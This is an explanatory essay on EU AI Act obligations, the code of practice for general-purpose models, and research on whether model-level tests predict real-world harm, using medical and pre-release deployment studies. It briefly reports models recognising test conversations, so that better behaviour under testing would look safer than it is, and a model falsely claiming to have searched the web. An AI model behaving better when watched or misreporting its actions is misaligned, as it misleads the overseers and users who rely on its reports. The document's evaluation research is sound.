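The EU's AI Act mostly regulates systems. Nolte and colleagues read its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems as requiring providers to assess each component separately, including every model, and then combine the results to judge the whole system. Combining them is difficult if the danger comes from an interaction, as when an assistant orders two tablets and a pharmacy's program substitutes stronger ones.

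General-purpose models are the exception. Their developers have duties even if nobody has built a high-risk system with them, and the duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the European Commission can change. Developers of these models have to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. If one of these models is part of a high-risk system, both sets of duties apply. The model duties began in August 2025, well before the postponed duties for high-risk systems.

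Robustness depends on the conditions in which a system has to work, so one could defend the Act's lack of an explicit robustness duty for these models. But a clinic that builds on someone else's model can do little if that model makes errors when the names of medicines are misspelled.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the model duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, and to assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Although the chapter is about models, it asks developers to consider the systems that people might foreseeably build with them. Signatories also track serious incidents after release and report them to the EU's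 AI Office. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Dobbe complained in early 2025 that the drafters had put technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups, when safety depends on how the two interact.

Developers' tests before release also focus on what a model can do. McDermid and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which set "critical capability levels" for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks automatically. Engineers do not call these abilities hazards, because the same ability can be useful or harmful. An AI that gathers computing power without help could use it to search for signs of cancer or to spread copies of itself.

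McDermid and colleagues would cover both the model and the system that uses it in one safety case. The developer of a general-purpose model would supply evidence about its abilities, faults and safeguards, and the builders of each system would use that evidence to argue that their system is safe in its particular setting. Suppose a developer trained a model on French road signs and reports that it does worse on signs unlike them. Engineers who want to use the model in German cars would then have to find out which German signs differ from the French ones and whether misreading a sign could cause a crash.

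Checks on whole systems lag behind this plan. Casper and Mindermann write that audits of system safety and of organisations are still uncommon in AI.

### Each component at its own level

Testers can measure some part of most components on a model, but not always the part that matters to a patient:

| Component | What testers can measure on the model | What they can learn only from the system in use |
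| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | the share of right answers on a fixed test | whether real users ask clear questions and act on the answers |
| Reliability | whether it gives the same answer again | whether the service does what its owner requires for a month or a year |
| Robustness | how far accuracy falls after a stated change to the input | which changes occur in practice, and who notices the errors |
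| Resilience | – | how fast the service recovers, and what it loses |
| Security | how often trick wording or planted instructions succeed | what an attacker gains, and how well staff protect passwords and data |
| Privacy | how much training text it repeats | whether the organisation has a lawful reason to use data, and who receives it |
| Protection from harm | dangerous abilities and a tendency to break rules | how likely and severe the harm is, who bears it, and whether it is acceptable |

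Resilience belongs to the system rather than the model, because recovery depends on what surrounds the model. If a clinic's database fails, for example, requests are lost unless engineers have built a queue to hold them. Data protection is a duty of organisations, so one hospital can break the law while another complies, even if both run identical models on the same kind of records. How much risk is acceptable depends on who is exposed to it and what alternatives they have.

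For programs that predict what will happen around a machine, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates safety claims about the model, planning and operation. If a car forecasts where pedestrians will be in three seconds, testers can check the model by comparing its forecasts with where the pedestrians went. At the planning level, they check whether forecasting errors change the car's chosen path. An error of half a metre may not matter on an empty road but could be fatal beside a crossing. At the operational level, they check whether people monitor the car, intervene in time and can undo a faulty update.

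### How well tests of a model predict harm

One large medical experiment found that results from model tests did not reliably predict harm in use, which limits how far regulators can depend on them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of invented medical cases. Some consulted one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who had no assigned model.

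Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also ignored correct suggestions. The models' scores on medical exam questions barely correlated with how well people did, and tests with AI programs playing the patients were only slightly better predictors. The participants were not actually ill. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may help people more.

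OpenAI's researchers had more success at predicting how a model itself would behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted misbehaviour in the new replies and compared it with misbehaviour after release. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. An older kind of test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

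One reason may be that the older tests are easy to recognise. An AI model used as a detector labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that behaves better during tests would look safer than it is.

The new method made large errors too. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would falsely claim to have searched the web when it had only used the browser as a calculator. The actual figure was 35.2. Averaged over all types of misbehaviour, their forecasts for that model were no better than assuming no change. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The study also counted misbehaviour rather than harm, and a false claim to have searched the web may hurt nobody.

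To estimate how much harm a model's misbehaviour causes, researchers need to know how often each situation arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by the frequency of the request. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about medicines and 1% of questions about poisons, and a service gets 200,000 of the first and 50 of the second each month. It will give 2,000 bad replies about medicines each month and one about poisons every two months. Researchers would then have to estimate how many of those replies lead to harm and how serious the harm is.

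*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the scoring method affected the results more than the choice of questions. The benchmarks measured concrete harms validly but did much worse on harms that depend on norms or context, as one would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing emails. Tests can still support narrower claims, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that people should ask which claims a test establishes instead of whether tests work. By the rule of three, if a system gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful replies to similar prompts is probably below 0.6%. That limit is useful for assessing common harms, but it is too high to be much help with rare catastrophes.

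A more direct experiment would rotate five models through ten prescription services, with two months for each model in each service, and record the harms. If the same models caused the most harm everywhere, and their test scores had predicted this, testing models would deserve more weight. If harm depended mainly on the service, regulators should spend more of their time inspecting services. The services would also have to record near misses, because serious harms are too rare to count in two months.

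Such a trial could not settle the question for epidemics or the loss of human control. Researchers could instead give volunteers models with different test scores, ask the volunteers to do harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and measure how much each model helps. If the scores predict how much the models help, a developer has good reason to act on them before release, even without knowing who will use the model.
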